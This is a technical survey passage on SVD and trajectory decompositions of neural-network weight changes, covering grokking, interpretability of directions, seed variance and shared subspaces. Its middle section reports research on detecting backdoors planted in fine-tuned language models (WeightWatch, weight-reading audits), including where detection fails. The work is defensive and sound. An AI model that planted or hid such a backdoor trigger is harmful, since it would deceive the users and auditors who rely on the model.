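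Removal tests can mislead, as an earlier version of this experiment did. Xu first removed the measured directions from AdamW's finished updates instead of from the gradient, and this seemed to speed up grokking by a factor of 1.21. The effect disappeared when Xu changed the gradient before AdamW processed it. Xu's explanation is that AdamW's running averages still contained the full gradient in the first version, so information about the removed directions leaked into later steps.

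Xu concludes that the speedup comes from having only three directions, whichever they are, and that most of the ordinary movement of the attention weights is unnecessary for grokking. A simpler possibility is that the speedup comes from nearly freezing the attention weights. The attention layers have 131,072 weights, and three random directions in a space that large contain on average 0.002% of a vector's squared length, or about 0.5% of its length. Xu mentions no rescaling afterwards, so in the version that restricted finished updates, keeping three random directions would have left the attention weights almost frozen. The network still grokked 2.28 times faster than normal.

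When Xu restricted the gradient instead, only a tiny part of it remained, which AdamW would have enlarged to a step of ordinary size. That part is nearly perpendicular to the full gradient, so the attention weights would have moved almost at random. The updates also no longer lie in three directions, because AdamW averages gradients over steps and rescales each weight's update separately.

The experiment may therefore show that this network groks sooner when its attention layers hardly learn, and that its other layers can learn the task. Training the network with its attention weights frozen from the start would test this. If it also grokked more than twice as fast, the number of directions would have little to do with the speedup.

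### Rebuilding a finished model from a few directions

One can also train without restrictions and then rebuild the final weights from a few directions. Xu did this in the study that compared trajectory and matrix decompositions of small transformers. In every case, Xu compressed only the main transformer layers and left the embeddings and output layers at their trained values.

| What the rebuilt model keeps | Accuracy |
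|---|---|
| Five trajectory directions | 93–99% |
| The 64 strongest pieces of each layer's ΔW | 3–87% |
| Half the directions from one SVD of all the final matrices, each flattened into a row | 1–11% |

Guessing would give about 1% accuracy. Most models were still near that level with the 50 strongest pieces of each matrix, which held about 88% of the energy. Accuracy began to recover only at around 80 to 100 pieces, in layers that were 128 or 256 wide. The output layers were much easier to compress, and 64 pieces of each were enough for more than 99% accuracy.

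The failure of the matrix decompositions is good evidence that strength doesn't measure usefulness. The clearest results came from changing the weight decay. Models rebuilt from 64 pieces per matrix had accuracies of 67 to 87% with the weakest weight decay and 3 to 8% with the strongest, yet the energy was spread over the pieces in almost the same way. You couldn't tell from the strengths alone which models depended on their weak pieces.

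The trajectory directions show a similar mismatch. The leading direction accounted for 90 to 97% of the energy, but Xu puts the accuracy from the first two together at only about 40 to 60%. Two were enough for the largest model when weight decay was strong. Otherwise, the third, fourth and fifth directions accounted for most of the remaining accuracy, though they had at most a few per cent of the energy.

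The trajectory directions were bound to do well because Xu's checkpoints reach almost to the end of the run. The total weight change is itself a single direction in weight space, and adding it to the starting weights rebuilds the trained model exactly. The result shows that a few directions are enough to store the outcome of training, but not that training could reach that outcome by moving the weights only along those directions.

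Removing any one of the first three trajectory directions from the finished model destroyed its accuracy on all three arithmetic tasks. In Xu's other experiment, removing three directions throughout training made almost no difference. The experiments removed different directions, but both results would be possible even with the same ones. A network still in training can reach a different solution that doesn't use the removed part of the displacement, while a finished model gets no further training to make up for the loss.

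A better test of trajectory directions is to train a network only along them. Song and colleagues cite other researchers who sampled weights along a training path, used PCA to find 15 directions, and trained ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 within those directions without losing test accuracy. Directions taken from a training path can therefore be enough for learning, unlike the steepest directions of the Hessian. But finding them required some training first, and the result doesn't show that a network needs those particular 15.

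## Whether a direction can be given a meaning

A direction can be useful to a network without matching anything a person could name. Many researchers want to identify a leading direction as the network's arithmetic, its tendency to refuse requests, or a planted backdoor. The SVD doesn't guarantee that its directions can be labelled this way. It finds the directions with the most squared movement under constraints from linear algebra, and those constraints can blend, flip or rotate what the network has learned. Several groups have still found directions that match recognizable behaviours, some of them well down the ranking.

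### Forced right angles and arbitrary signs

The SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the behaviours a network learned are perpendicular. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a layer two equally strong behaviours, one mapping input pattern x to output pattern p and the other mapping y to q. The inputs are perpendicular, the outputs are 60 degrees apart, and all four patterns have length one. The weight change is ΔW = pxᵀ + qyᵀ, and its output directions are the eigenvectors of ΔWΔWᵀ = ppᵀ + qqᵀ. These point along p + q and p − q, with eigenvalues of 1 + cos 60° = 1.5 and 1 − cos 60° = 0.5.

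The SVD therefore returns a strong direction halfway between the two behaviours, with 75% of the energy, and a weak one for the difference between them, with 25%. Neither direction is one of the behaviours, and nothing in the ranking reveals that they were equally strong. (The two skills in the earlier four-update example were perpendicular, and still came out mixed because they grew at the same time.)

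Requiring the directions to be perpendicular also limits their number. A layer with 128 outputs can have only 128 perpendicular output patterns, but a network can store more features than that by letting them overlap slightly. When it does, at best some of the SVD's directions will be averages of several features.

The signs are arbitrary too, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ equals uvᵀ. So if u lies close to the model's representation of the word "sorry", we can't tell from that alone whether training made apologies more or less likely.

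### Equal and nearly equal strengths

When two strengths are equal, the SVD doesn't determine the individual directions at all. Take the 2 by 2 matrix M with 3 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. One valid decomposition is

M = 3 (1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + 3 (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

and another is

M = 3 (0.71, 0.71)(0.71, 0.71)ᵀ + 3 (0.71, −0.71)(0.71, −0.71)ᵀ

In the second version, every entry of one product is ½, while the other has ½ on the diagonal and −½ off it, so the off-diagonal entries cancel when the products are added. Rotating both directions by any other angle works equally well. If (1, 0) stood for French and (0, 1) for German, the software could return either the two languages or two mixtures of them, and which pair it returns might depend on rounding.

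Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause almost the same problem. The next table shows how far the directions turn when we add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix.

| Strengths before the change | Rotation of the directions |
|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.3° |
| 3 and 2.9 | 5.7° |
| 3 and 2.98 | 22.5° |
| 3 and 3 | 45° |

In symbols, the Davis–Kahan limit that Xu relies on is, for a symmetric matrix and a change E,

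sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

Here θ is the angle by which a direction turns, ‖E‖ is the most that E can stretch a unit vector, and δ is the distance from the direction's eigenvalue to the nearest other eigenvalue after the change. With strengths of 3 and 2.9, the limit is 0.01/0.101, or about 5.7 degrees, so the directions turn almost as far as the theorem allows.

For an ordinary displacement matrix, one applies the theorem to ΔWΔWᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared strengths. Direction k is stable if σ_k² is far from both σ_{k−1}² and σ_{k+1}² compared with the noise. A group of directions can be stable even if its members aren't. For example, the 20 strongest directions may rotate freely among themselves but still span nearly the same space if the gap between the 20th and the 21st is large.

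Real spectra often fail this condition beyond the first direction. In the reinforcement learning displacements described earlier, for example, most neighbouring strengths are close together. Xu found that in small transformers learning modular arithmetic, the two largest strengths of the attention matrices became almost equal shortly before grokking and separated afterwards. The leading directions are therefore least reliable just before grokking, when researchers would most want to interpret them.

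### Watching for backdoors

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model usually can't see its training data, so they can't search it for signs of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for backdoors by decomposing the matrix ΔW, which requires only the fine-tuned and original weights.

In each layer, they decompose the changes to two matrices, which produce the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each. Their method, WeightWatch, then monitors the model during ordinary conversations. At every token, it computes the cosine similarity between each direction and the model's activations, the internal numbers that one layer passes to the next. It records the highest and lowest similarity for each direction and flags any conversation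 that falls outside the range recorded so far. Because it records both extremes, the arbitrary sign of a direction doesn't affect which conversations it flags.

Most of the test models refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The table shows how often WeightWatch flagged a triggered conversation by the end of the model's answer.

| Training that planted the backdoor | Trigger | Backdoor uses flagged | False alarms |
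|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four designs, each in one model | 100% in all four | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word, or two together | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | One phrase | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan's summary says WeightWatch catches 93% to 100% of backdoor uses with false alarms below 1%, which leaves out the second row. They attribute the failure in that row to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with three invented trigger words, WeightWatch still caught only 69.7% of its completions. The weaker results all come from backdoors that respond to any of several words, which may spread the behaviour over more directions.

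The evidence that the directions mean anything is the detection rate, not the low rate of false alarms. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, and this would also be true of random directions. A run with 20 random directions per matrix would show how much of the detection rate comes from the SVD.

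Separating the directions helps detection. A cruder detector measures only the total change that fine-tuning made to the activations. On five models trained with poisoned feedback, it caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. Safety training also changes the activations a great deal, and a single total can't distinguish that change from a backdoor. Subtracting the original weights mattered too. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the originals, detection was perfect for two of the five models and no better than chance for another.

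In a case study of one of these models, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether the request was harmful or harmless. It was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so a rank-1 version of the model or a list of the top ten directions would have left it out. Strength helped narrow thousands of directions to 20 per matrix, but it didn't show which one separated the prompts. Finding that direction takes prompts that contain the trigger, which a defender wouldn't have, so WeightWatch has to monitor all the directions at once.

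Results varied more for models trained to forget something. WeightWatch flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of those about dangerous biology and cybersecurity in a model trained to forget those subjects.

### Putting names to directions

Monitoring can use a direction that nobody can describe, as long as it reacts to the trigger, but auditing a model for unknown changes requires a description. To get descriptions, Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through instruction-following versions of three open models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. For each direction, they gave GPT-5.1 ten conversations from each end of its range and asked for a summary of at most ten words.

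The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. In a separate test with 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. A reader of the summaries could have predicted that Qwen would use emoji most, but not that OLMo would use them about four times as often as Llama.

Many directions had no single theme. At one end of the second-strongest direction of an attention matrix in Llama, GPT-5.1 found Chinese political writing, programming help, explanations of Japanese, and a question about the First World War. The most extreme conversation was political, so anyone who read only that one would have called the direction political.

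OLMo's training data is public, so the summaries can be checked against it. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of a sample of that data, but no summary mentioned politics. Three summaries mentioned instructions for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1%. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training data can be present without changing a model's behaviour. That is reasonable, but it also makes it hard to use the training data to show that a description is wrong.

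### A one-page summary of the weights

An audit based on conversations can't reveal a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, November 2026) avoids this limit by running no text through the model. The study used Gemma 3 270M, a small model that Bulut fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the model write code that contacted an address ending in .invalid instead of .test.

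A script writes a page about each weight change, with two tables. For the first, it takes the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix that writes to the activations, plus the changes to individual neurons, and computes their inner products with the output vectors of all 262,144 vocabulary tokens. It uses absolute values because the signs are arbitrary, so this table can show that a word is affected but not whether it became more likely. The second table uses the whole change in the last feed-forward layer, without an SVD, and lists the words that the change promotes where the model is about to write a given token, such as "test".

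Bulut then gave GPT-6 Astra the page and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and asked it to judge whether the fine-tuning did anything else relevant to security. For comparison, Bulut also gave it a page made by running the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks and listing the words that had become more likely.

| Fine-tuned models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the models' outputs |
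|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, backdoored | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Full fine-tuning, clean | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| LoRA, backdoored | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| LoRA, clean | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra correctly described the change of address in all 40 cases it caught from the weights. It flagged none of the 47 backdoored models after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change, but flagged 41 after Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. Its verdict therefore depended on real evidence in the weights. But a short rule-based script given the same page was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra, averaged over the kinds of review that called for a flag and the kinds that didn't. That difference could be due to chance.

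Much of the success may come from the table that doesn't use an SVD. In three development models, the 16 strongest directions held only 15% to 19% of the energy of the change in a typical feed-forward output matrix. Those directions showed the old ending and the new one together in only 10 of 17 backdoored development models.

The LoRA results come closest to testing the singular directions alone, because these adapters changed only the attention matrices and left the other table empty. A form of "invalid" appeared on only seven of the 48 pages, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them. Low energy can't explain this failure, because the adapters had rank 8 or 16, so 16 directions were enough to capture the whole change in what each attention head writes. The output of an attention layer passes through later layers before the model chooses a word, so comparing it directly with the vocabulary can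 miss its effect.

Bulut designed the page around this kind of backdoor, and the page worked less well for others. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a different new ending, but none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It flagged only two of 16 models with harmful changes that another language model had proposed.

An add-on trained for the purpose can read LoRA changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained one that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own weight change. They used 4,660 rank-1 changes, each of which taught a model to bring up a hidden topic after a secret code, and tested the add-on on 100 others. Its guesses at the hidden topic scored 4.76 out of 5 in one test, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the model's answers to 20 ordinary questions. A rank-1 change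 has only one direction per matrix, so the directions did not need to be ranked, but training the add-on still took thousands of labelled examples. An add-on trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news stories that a model had learned.

### Descriptions of directions in CLIP

Directions are easier to name in CLIP, which represents images and text in one shared space, because researchers can compare them directly with words. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, fine-tuned CLIP to recognize flowers, pets or birds. They then decomposed the change in each attention head's value-output (VO) matrix, which determines what information the head passes on, and described every output direction with a short weighted list of concepts.

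A language model judged that most of these lists fitted the subject of the fine-tuning. The flower model's strongest directions matched concepts such as "alpine flowers", the pet model's matched "english bulldog", and the bird model's matched "black catbird". The method favours concepts that resemble those already on the list, so the lists would look somewhat coherent anyway. But it uses no information about the training task, so this preference does not explain why the concepts relate to flowers or birds.

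When CLIP learns to classify images, the gradient pushes each image's representation towards the text for the right answer and away from the text for wrong ones, in the space that images and text share. The output directions of ΔW may resemble the labels simply because of this training, whatever visual features the model learned to use.

A control experiment by Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, supports this explanation. They fine-tuned CLIP on 13 kinds of financial chart and examined the two strongest VO directions in each of 96 attention heads. A direction counted as task-related if its ten-phrase description included a financial phrase and it matched such a phrase better than 99.9% of random directions did. Of the 96 heads, 41 had a task-related direction. They also fine-tuned the model on the same images with generic text in place of the financial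 labels. The model still learned the training task, with its loss falling from 0.527 to 0.037, but no head had a task-related direction.

Liao and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions predict what happens when someone edits the weights. They kept only the VO part of the fine-tuning, reset all other weights to their original values, and measured how much of the accuracy improvement remained. Next, they removed the task-related directions from this reduced model and, for comparison, the same number of random directions in the same heads. The last column of the table gives the extra loss from removing the described directions, in percentage points of the full improvement.

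| Images | Heads with a task-related direction | Improvement kept by VO changes alone | Extra loss from removing described directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 41 of 96 | 81% | 37 points |
| Flowers | 74 of 96 | 55% | 8 points |
| Satellite photographs | 71 of 96 | 87% | 74 points |
| Aircraft | 61 of 96 | 43% | 10 points |
| Flowers, smaller model | 16 of 72 | 44% | 18 points |

Removing the described directions did more damage than removing random ones in every case. Liao and colleagues had also set a stricter standard, that removal should eliminate at least half of what the VO changes had kept, but only the satellite model met it. The number of readable heads did not predict the damage well, since the flower and satellite models had almost the same number but the satellite model lost nine times as much.

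Even the damage that did occur may not be due to what the directions mean. Each described direction was one of the two strongest in its head, and the random ones weren't matched for strength, so strong directions without a readable description might have been just as important. Removing those would be a fairer comparison. The edit also erased whatever the original model did along the same directions. In the chart model, the fine-tuned matrices were on average about 28 times as large as the fine-tuning changes along the chosen directions.

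The order of the edits can also change the conclusion, much as it did in the causal tests on training. Restoring the chart model's original VO weights while keeping the rest of the fine-tuning did not reduce its 98.5% accuracy. The 41 readable heads would seem irrelevant from that edit alone, but the VO changes could supply 81% of the improvement by themselves.

### Components of grokking networks

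Small networks that learn modular arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers know how some of them compute the answer. A network that adds a and b modulo 97 can represent the numbers as waves with a few frequencies and combine the waves using trigonometric identities. A direction with a clear meaning might therefore correspond to one frequency.

The reader who found five large strengths in the saved weights of a grokking network also tried to interpret the five components. The strongest was spread over many frequencies, and the reader was fairly sure it represented memorization, because subtracting it improved accuracy on new examples. The other four used only a few frequencies, but the reader couldn't work out what each one did, even though the network's method of calculation was well understood. The memorization interpretation may be wrong, because the saved weights include their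 random starting values, and the strongest component could contain much of these unless someone subtracted the average. The starting values would also be spread over many frequencies, and removing them could improve accuracy for the same reason that removing noise does.

Xu likewise found that the strongest directions in recent updates don't match individual parts of the network. Each direction affected many attention heads, and moving the weights along it changed the activations in about 40 of 128 dimensions. Xu also compared which features the three strongest directions affected, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that are rarely active. These sets of features overlapped no more than those affected by random directions in weight space. The overlap was 0.25 to 0.60 for the strongest directions and averaged 0.30 to 0.83 for random ones, where 1 means identical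 sets. It had seemed meaningful only in comparison with randomly chosen features, which would give an overlap of 0.02.

Xu proposes "functional modes" in place of parts. Xu moves the weights slightly along a direction and records how much the activations change for every pair of inputs (a, b). For addition, Xu averages these changes over all pairs with the same sum modulo 97 and measures how much of the variation in the 97 averages comes from a single frequency.

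| Direction, by strength | Main frequency | Share of the variation at that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 33% |
| 2 | 26 | 16% |
| 3 | 25 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 18% |
| 5 | 26 | 12% |

Xu compares these shares with 2%, the value if all 48 frequencies were equally strong. But the measure uses only the strongest frequency, which will exceed the average even in noise. For 97 independent random numbers, the strongest frequency's expected share is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/48)/48, or about 9%. The first and third directions are still well above that, though the second and fourth stand out less. The third-strongest direction has the clearest single frequency, so again the order of the directions by strength doesn't match their order by readability.

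The results for multiplication are better evidence, because they depend on choosing the right description. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. When Xu grouped the inputs by the sum of their exponents instead of by their product, the leading direction's share at one frequency rose from 5% to 32%. The same regrouping weakened the pattern for addition, as expected.

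The account works less well for the other two tasks. For subtraction, the leading directions were no more concentrated than the weaker ones, which Xu reports as a negative result. For a² + b², Xu tried five ways of describing the inputs, and the largest shares were only 10% to 15%. Wave patterns that combine addition and multiplication explained at most 16% of the change in the activations, compared with 4% without the combinations.

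Even in the successful cases, the pattern may come from the finished network and not from the direction. A network that computes with frequency 26 could respond to almost any disturbance in a pattern with that frequency, and the fifth direction also peaks there. Weight decay adds to this concern because it supplied most of the movement along the leading direction after grokking in Xu's other grokking experiments, and shrinking the weights of such a network could produce a frequency-26 pattern without any new learning. Testing random directions in the same trained network, as Xu did for the sparse features, would help to settle this. Directions in language models are harder to interpret because nobody knows in advance which patterns to look for in place of the frequencies.

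## What a single training run can and cannot show

A direction can be strong, useful and interpretable in one network and still be an accident of that training run. A decomposition can't show whether it is, because it describes the exact path of a single run, including any accidents. Testing whether a pattern recurs requires training again with different starting weights, a different order of examples, or different data.

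Honarvar trained 225 small transformers on each of three tasks, varying the seed, depth, sequence length and vocabulary, and the results give an idea of how much runs can differ. The effective numbers of directions given earlier are averages over these runs: 3.8 for copying (standard deviation 0.4), 11.0 for pattern completion (3.9) and 13.0 for random labels (3.2). Copying clearly uses fewer directions than the other two. But if the values are roughly normally distributed, a single pattern-completion run would show more directions than a single random-label run about a third of the time, even though its average is lower.

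### One path with many overlapping windows

A run of 10,000 steps has 10,000 updates, but each starts from the weights the last one produced, so a chance event early in training affects every later update. Saving checkpoints more often adds rows to the stack of weight changes, but the rows all come from the same run, so they can't show how much the results vary between runs.

Overlapping windows reduce the evidence further. Each of Xu's TinyStories runs has only 50 updates, so at most five of its 41 ten-update windows can be separate from one another. If the strength ratio in each window behaves like an average of ten unrelated numbers, one per update, then neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 and values two windows apart 0.8, falling to zero at ten. If the loss curve is about as smooth, a standard correction divides the 41 pairs of values by 1 + 2(0.9² + 0.8² + … + 0.1²) = 6.7,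 which leaves the equivalent of about six independent pairs.

The fewer independent pairs there are, the stronger a correlation must be to be significant. With 41 independent pairs, a correlation above 0.31 is significant at the usual 5% level. With six, it must exceed 0.81, and the highest correlation among Xu's four seeds was 0.74.

Repeated measurements within one run don't substitute for separate runs. Xu split each GPT-2 window into odd-numbered and even-numbered updates, and the two halves had their largest gap in the same place in 42 of 50 windows. This is good evidence that the measurement is fairly precise, although the mismatches clustered just after the change of data, where the gap was supposed to be most informative. Xu also divided the model into eight groups of layers and found that σ3/σ4 correlated with the loss at 0.82 to 0.92 in every group. But all eight groups went through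 the same change of data and learning rate, and Xu compared them with the same loss curve, so they are much closer to one observation than to eight.

### Curves that trend together

In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and tested whether one could explain the other. The usual significance test gave a false positive for about three-quarters of the pairs. Each walk tends to drift one way for long stretches, so two walks often move together or in opposite directions by chance. Longer walks produce even more false positives, because the test counts every extra point as independent evidence.

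A strength ratio and a loss curve from a single run can correlate even if neither affects the other. The loss falls for most of the run, the ratio changes slowly because its windows overlap, and both respond to the learning-rate schedule. Xu subtracts a cubic curve from each series before comparing them, which removes the slowest trend but leaves shorter fluctuations that can still match by chance.

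Dividing a run into stages can bring the trend back. For the collapse stage of the TinyStories runs, Xu reports an average correlation between σ2/σ3 and the loss of 0.64, 0.86 or 0.94, depending on how Xu drew the stage boundaries. The method that gave 0.94 put the boundaries where the ratio changed direction, so the ratio fell steadily within the stage. Any other falling quantity would correlate well with it. For example, a straight-line decline and an exponential decline to a seventh of its starting value have a correlation of 0.97.

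A better test would compare changes between separate windows, to see whether the ratio moves unusually far when the loss does. It would also be easy to pair the ratio from one of Xu's four seeds with the loss from another. If the 12 mismatched pairs correlate as strongly as the four matched ones, the schedule the seeds share is enough to explain the result.

### Choices made after seeing the data

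A decomposition involves many choices, and trying several before reporting the best one inflates the result. Take a run with the equivalent of six independent pairs, and nine strength ratios that have nothing to do with the loss. A single ratio would typically have a correlation of about 0.35 with the loss, in one direction or the other. The strongest of the nine would typically reach 0.77. (This treats the ratios as independent. Real ratios overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat.)

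The correlation of 0.87 that Xu found for GPT-2 is harder to dismiss as chance. That run had 50 windows, equivalent to about eight independent pairs, and the best of nine unrelated ratios would reach 0.87 only about 4% of the time. But that estimate assumes a choice among only nine ratios. Windows of 10, 20 and 30 updates give 57 ratios in total, and allowing delays of up to five checkpoints either way makes 627 possible correlations. Choosing the best group of layers would also raise the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. Choosing a cutoff gives similar freedom, as when the number of strong MNIST directions went from 40 to 200.

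A result that holds for every seed may still depend on settings that all the runs share. In *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and averaged the cosine similarity between the weights at every pair of epochs.

| Training settings | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Momentum and weight decay | 0.764 |
| No momentum | 0.901 |
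| No weight decay | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.979 |

Of the four runs, the one with the most consistent direction used the worst settings. Singh and colleagues compare weights rather than their displacements, so a network whose weights barely change from their random start also scores close to 1. They advise against extreme values for this reason.

### Why directions need not match between runs

With several runs, researchers can check whether the strongest directions agree. But if the networks started from different weights, a direct comparison can miss this agreement even when the networks have learned the same thing.

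Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's outputs. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that two networks can therefore compute the same function with weights that are far apart. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product of the factorials of the layer widths as a lower bound on the number of reorderings that preserve the outputs. A single hidden layer of 128 neurons has about 4 × 10^215 such reorderings.

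Suppose that two runs each teach one neuron to detect the input pattern x, but run A uses the first neuron and run B the second. With two neurons in the layer, the displacements are

ΔW_A = (x in row 1, zeros in row 2)

ΔW_B = (zeros in row 1, x in row 2)

Two weight changes that differ only in the order of the network's hidden units can have a cosine similarity of zero when flattened into vectors. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) shows that with the usual random starts, and with SGD or Adam, every reordering of a trained network is as likely as the original.

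Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change the strengths in a matrix decomposition, because shuffling the rows or columns of a matrix doesn't change its singular values. It doesn't change the strengths or coefficients in a trajectory decomposition either, because it shuffles every row of the stack in the same way. Researchers can therefore compare runs with different starts by how concentrated their strengths are and when each coefficient grows. They can also compare input patterns in the first layer, because the pixels of an image keep their order.

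For everything else, researchers can first reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. The algorithm searches an enormous number of orderings and chooses one that matches well, so even two unrelated networks would look more alike afterward. Researchers therefore need to run unrelated networks through the same matching as a control.

Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model mostly avoid the problem. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models and found an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99 in every block. To check that this similarity depended on neuron order, Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 feed-forward neurons in one block of a Qwen model. The block's outputs changed by less than 0.00001, but its similarity to the instruction-tuned version fell from about 1.000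 to 0.002.

Longer training weakens the match. Models with extensive further training on code or mathematics had similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their base model. That is still far above 0.002, so most of their neurons had probably stayed in the same positions.

A high similarity between whole models shows that their coordinates match, but it is almost no evidence that training moved them the same way. If two models start from the same weights and each moves by 1% of the length of those weights, in perpendicular directions, their final weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, while their displacements have a similarity of zero. A comparison of how training moved them therefore has to subtract the starting weights first.

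### Measuring overlap between subspaces

Comparing individual directions is risky even when the coordinates match, because directions with nearly equal strengths can rotate among themselves. Principal angles instead compare the subspaces spanned by groups of directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of these angles.

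Squaring the cosines and averaging them gives a convenient score. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so their mean squared overlap is 0.5. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a p-dimensional space, the expected score is

k/p

because a random unit vector has an average squared length of 1/p along each of the other subspace's k directions.

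For ten directions among 100 million weights, the overlap expected by chance is 0.0000001. An overlap of 0.001 is 10,000 times higher, but 99.9% of the squared length of one subspace's directions still lies outside the other subspace. Such a small baseline is also easy to exceed for trivial reasons. If both runs change only the same 1% of the weights, random subspaces within that 1% will overlap 100 times as much as random subspaces of all the weights.

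Weight decay can raise the overlap between two runs much further above chance, even if the runs have learned nothing in common. Suppose both start from the same weights, and shrinking those weights accounts for 10% of the squared length of each run's total weight change. If the rest is unrelated, the two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.1 and a squared overlap of 0.01, which is a million times the chance level for single directions in 100 million dimensions.

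Runs with random labels or a different task would make more informative comparisons, because they share the same starting weights, architecture and inputs. The overlap between two halves of one run gives a rough upper limit, since noise would make the halves differ somewhat even if they learned the same thing. Where such a baseline exists, the measured overlap can be only modestly higher. In reinforcement learning runs, for example, the positions of the changed weights overlapped by 0.58, compared with 0.44 expected by chance.

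Principal angles can also reveal agreement that is hard to see from cosine similarity alone. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, the rank-1 LoRA updates had near-zero cosine similarity to the leading pieces of full training, but their output patterns matched more closely than that. If the output patterns were 60 degrees apart and the input patterns 88 degrees apart, the matrices would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 × 0.035, or about 0.017.

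### A subspace shared by hundreds of models

In the largest comparison of weights, *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 versions of LLaMA-3-8B. They claim that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their task, data or starting weights. Their decomposition stacks the same layer from many finished models, so it finds directions shared across models rather than across different points in one training run.

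As a test, they left some models out, found the subspace from the others, and rebuilt the missing models within it.

| Models used to find the subspace | Original score of the left-out models | Score after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 vision transformers | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| 50 LoRA adapters | 73.7 | 55.8 |
| 450 LoRA adapters | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| ResNet-50s trained from scratch, subspace with 80% of the variance | 81.0% | 77.9% |

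The adapter scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a model's text matches a reference answer. Rebuilding the adapters from the leftover weaker directions worked far worse. Kaushik and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on new tasks by adjusting about 10,000 coefficients within a shared subspace, instead of all 86 million weights. It reached 90.1% on the image collection CIFAR-100, compared with 92.8% for full training, and 90.1% on flowers, compared with 98.8%. The shared directions are useful for models they weren't computed from.

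It is much less clear whether these subspaces are universal, because most of the models share a base model with others in the study. All 500 adapters modify the same Mistral model. In a Hacker News discussion titled *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), a reader called modeless objected that the 500 vision transformers were also fine-tuned from a single base model, and asked whether their similarity was surprising. Kaushik and colleagues, however, describe the same collection as having varied initializations.

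Subtracting the pretrained model that the fine-tuned models started from would help to settle this, but the algorithm subtracts one average per feature instead of the average model. Kaushik and colleagues list this among the ways their method departs from their theory. Some of what the fully fine-tuned models share may therefore be pretrained weights, unrelated to what they learned later. The adapters avoid this problem because their files leave out the base model, but their factors are not unique. A LoRA change ΔW is the product BA, which stays the same if B is doubled and A is halved. Kaushik and colleagues decompose B and A separately, and they acknowledge that their result therefore describes the stored factors and not necessarily ΔW.

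The nine ResNet-50s are a stronger test because each was trained from scratch, but their subspace was large. When it kept 80% of the variance, each model still needed about 2.1 million coefficients, compared with about 25 million weights. When it kept 95%, models left out of defining the subspace scored 80.85%, exactly the same as the models used to define it. One would expect this if the subspace had become large enough to hold almost any ResNet-50. At 60%, the left-out models scored 56.7%, against 62.7% for the others. Testing random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the success depends on the directions being shared.

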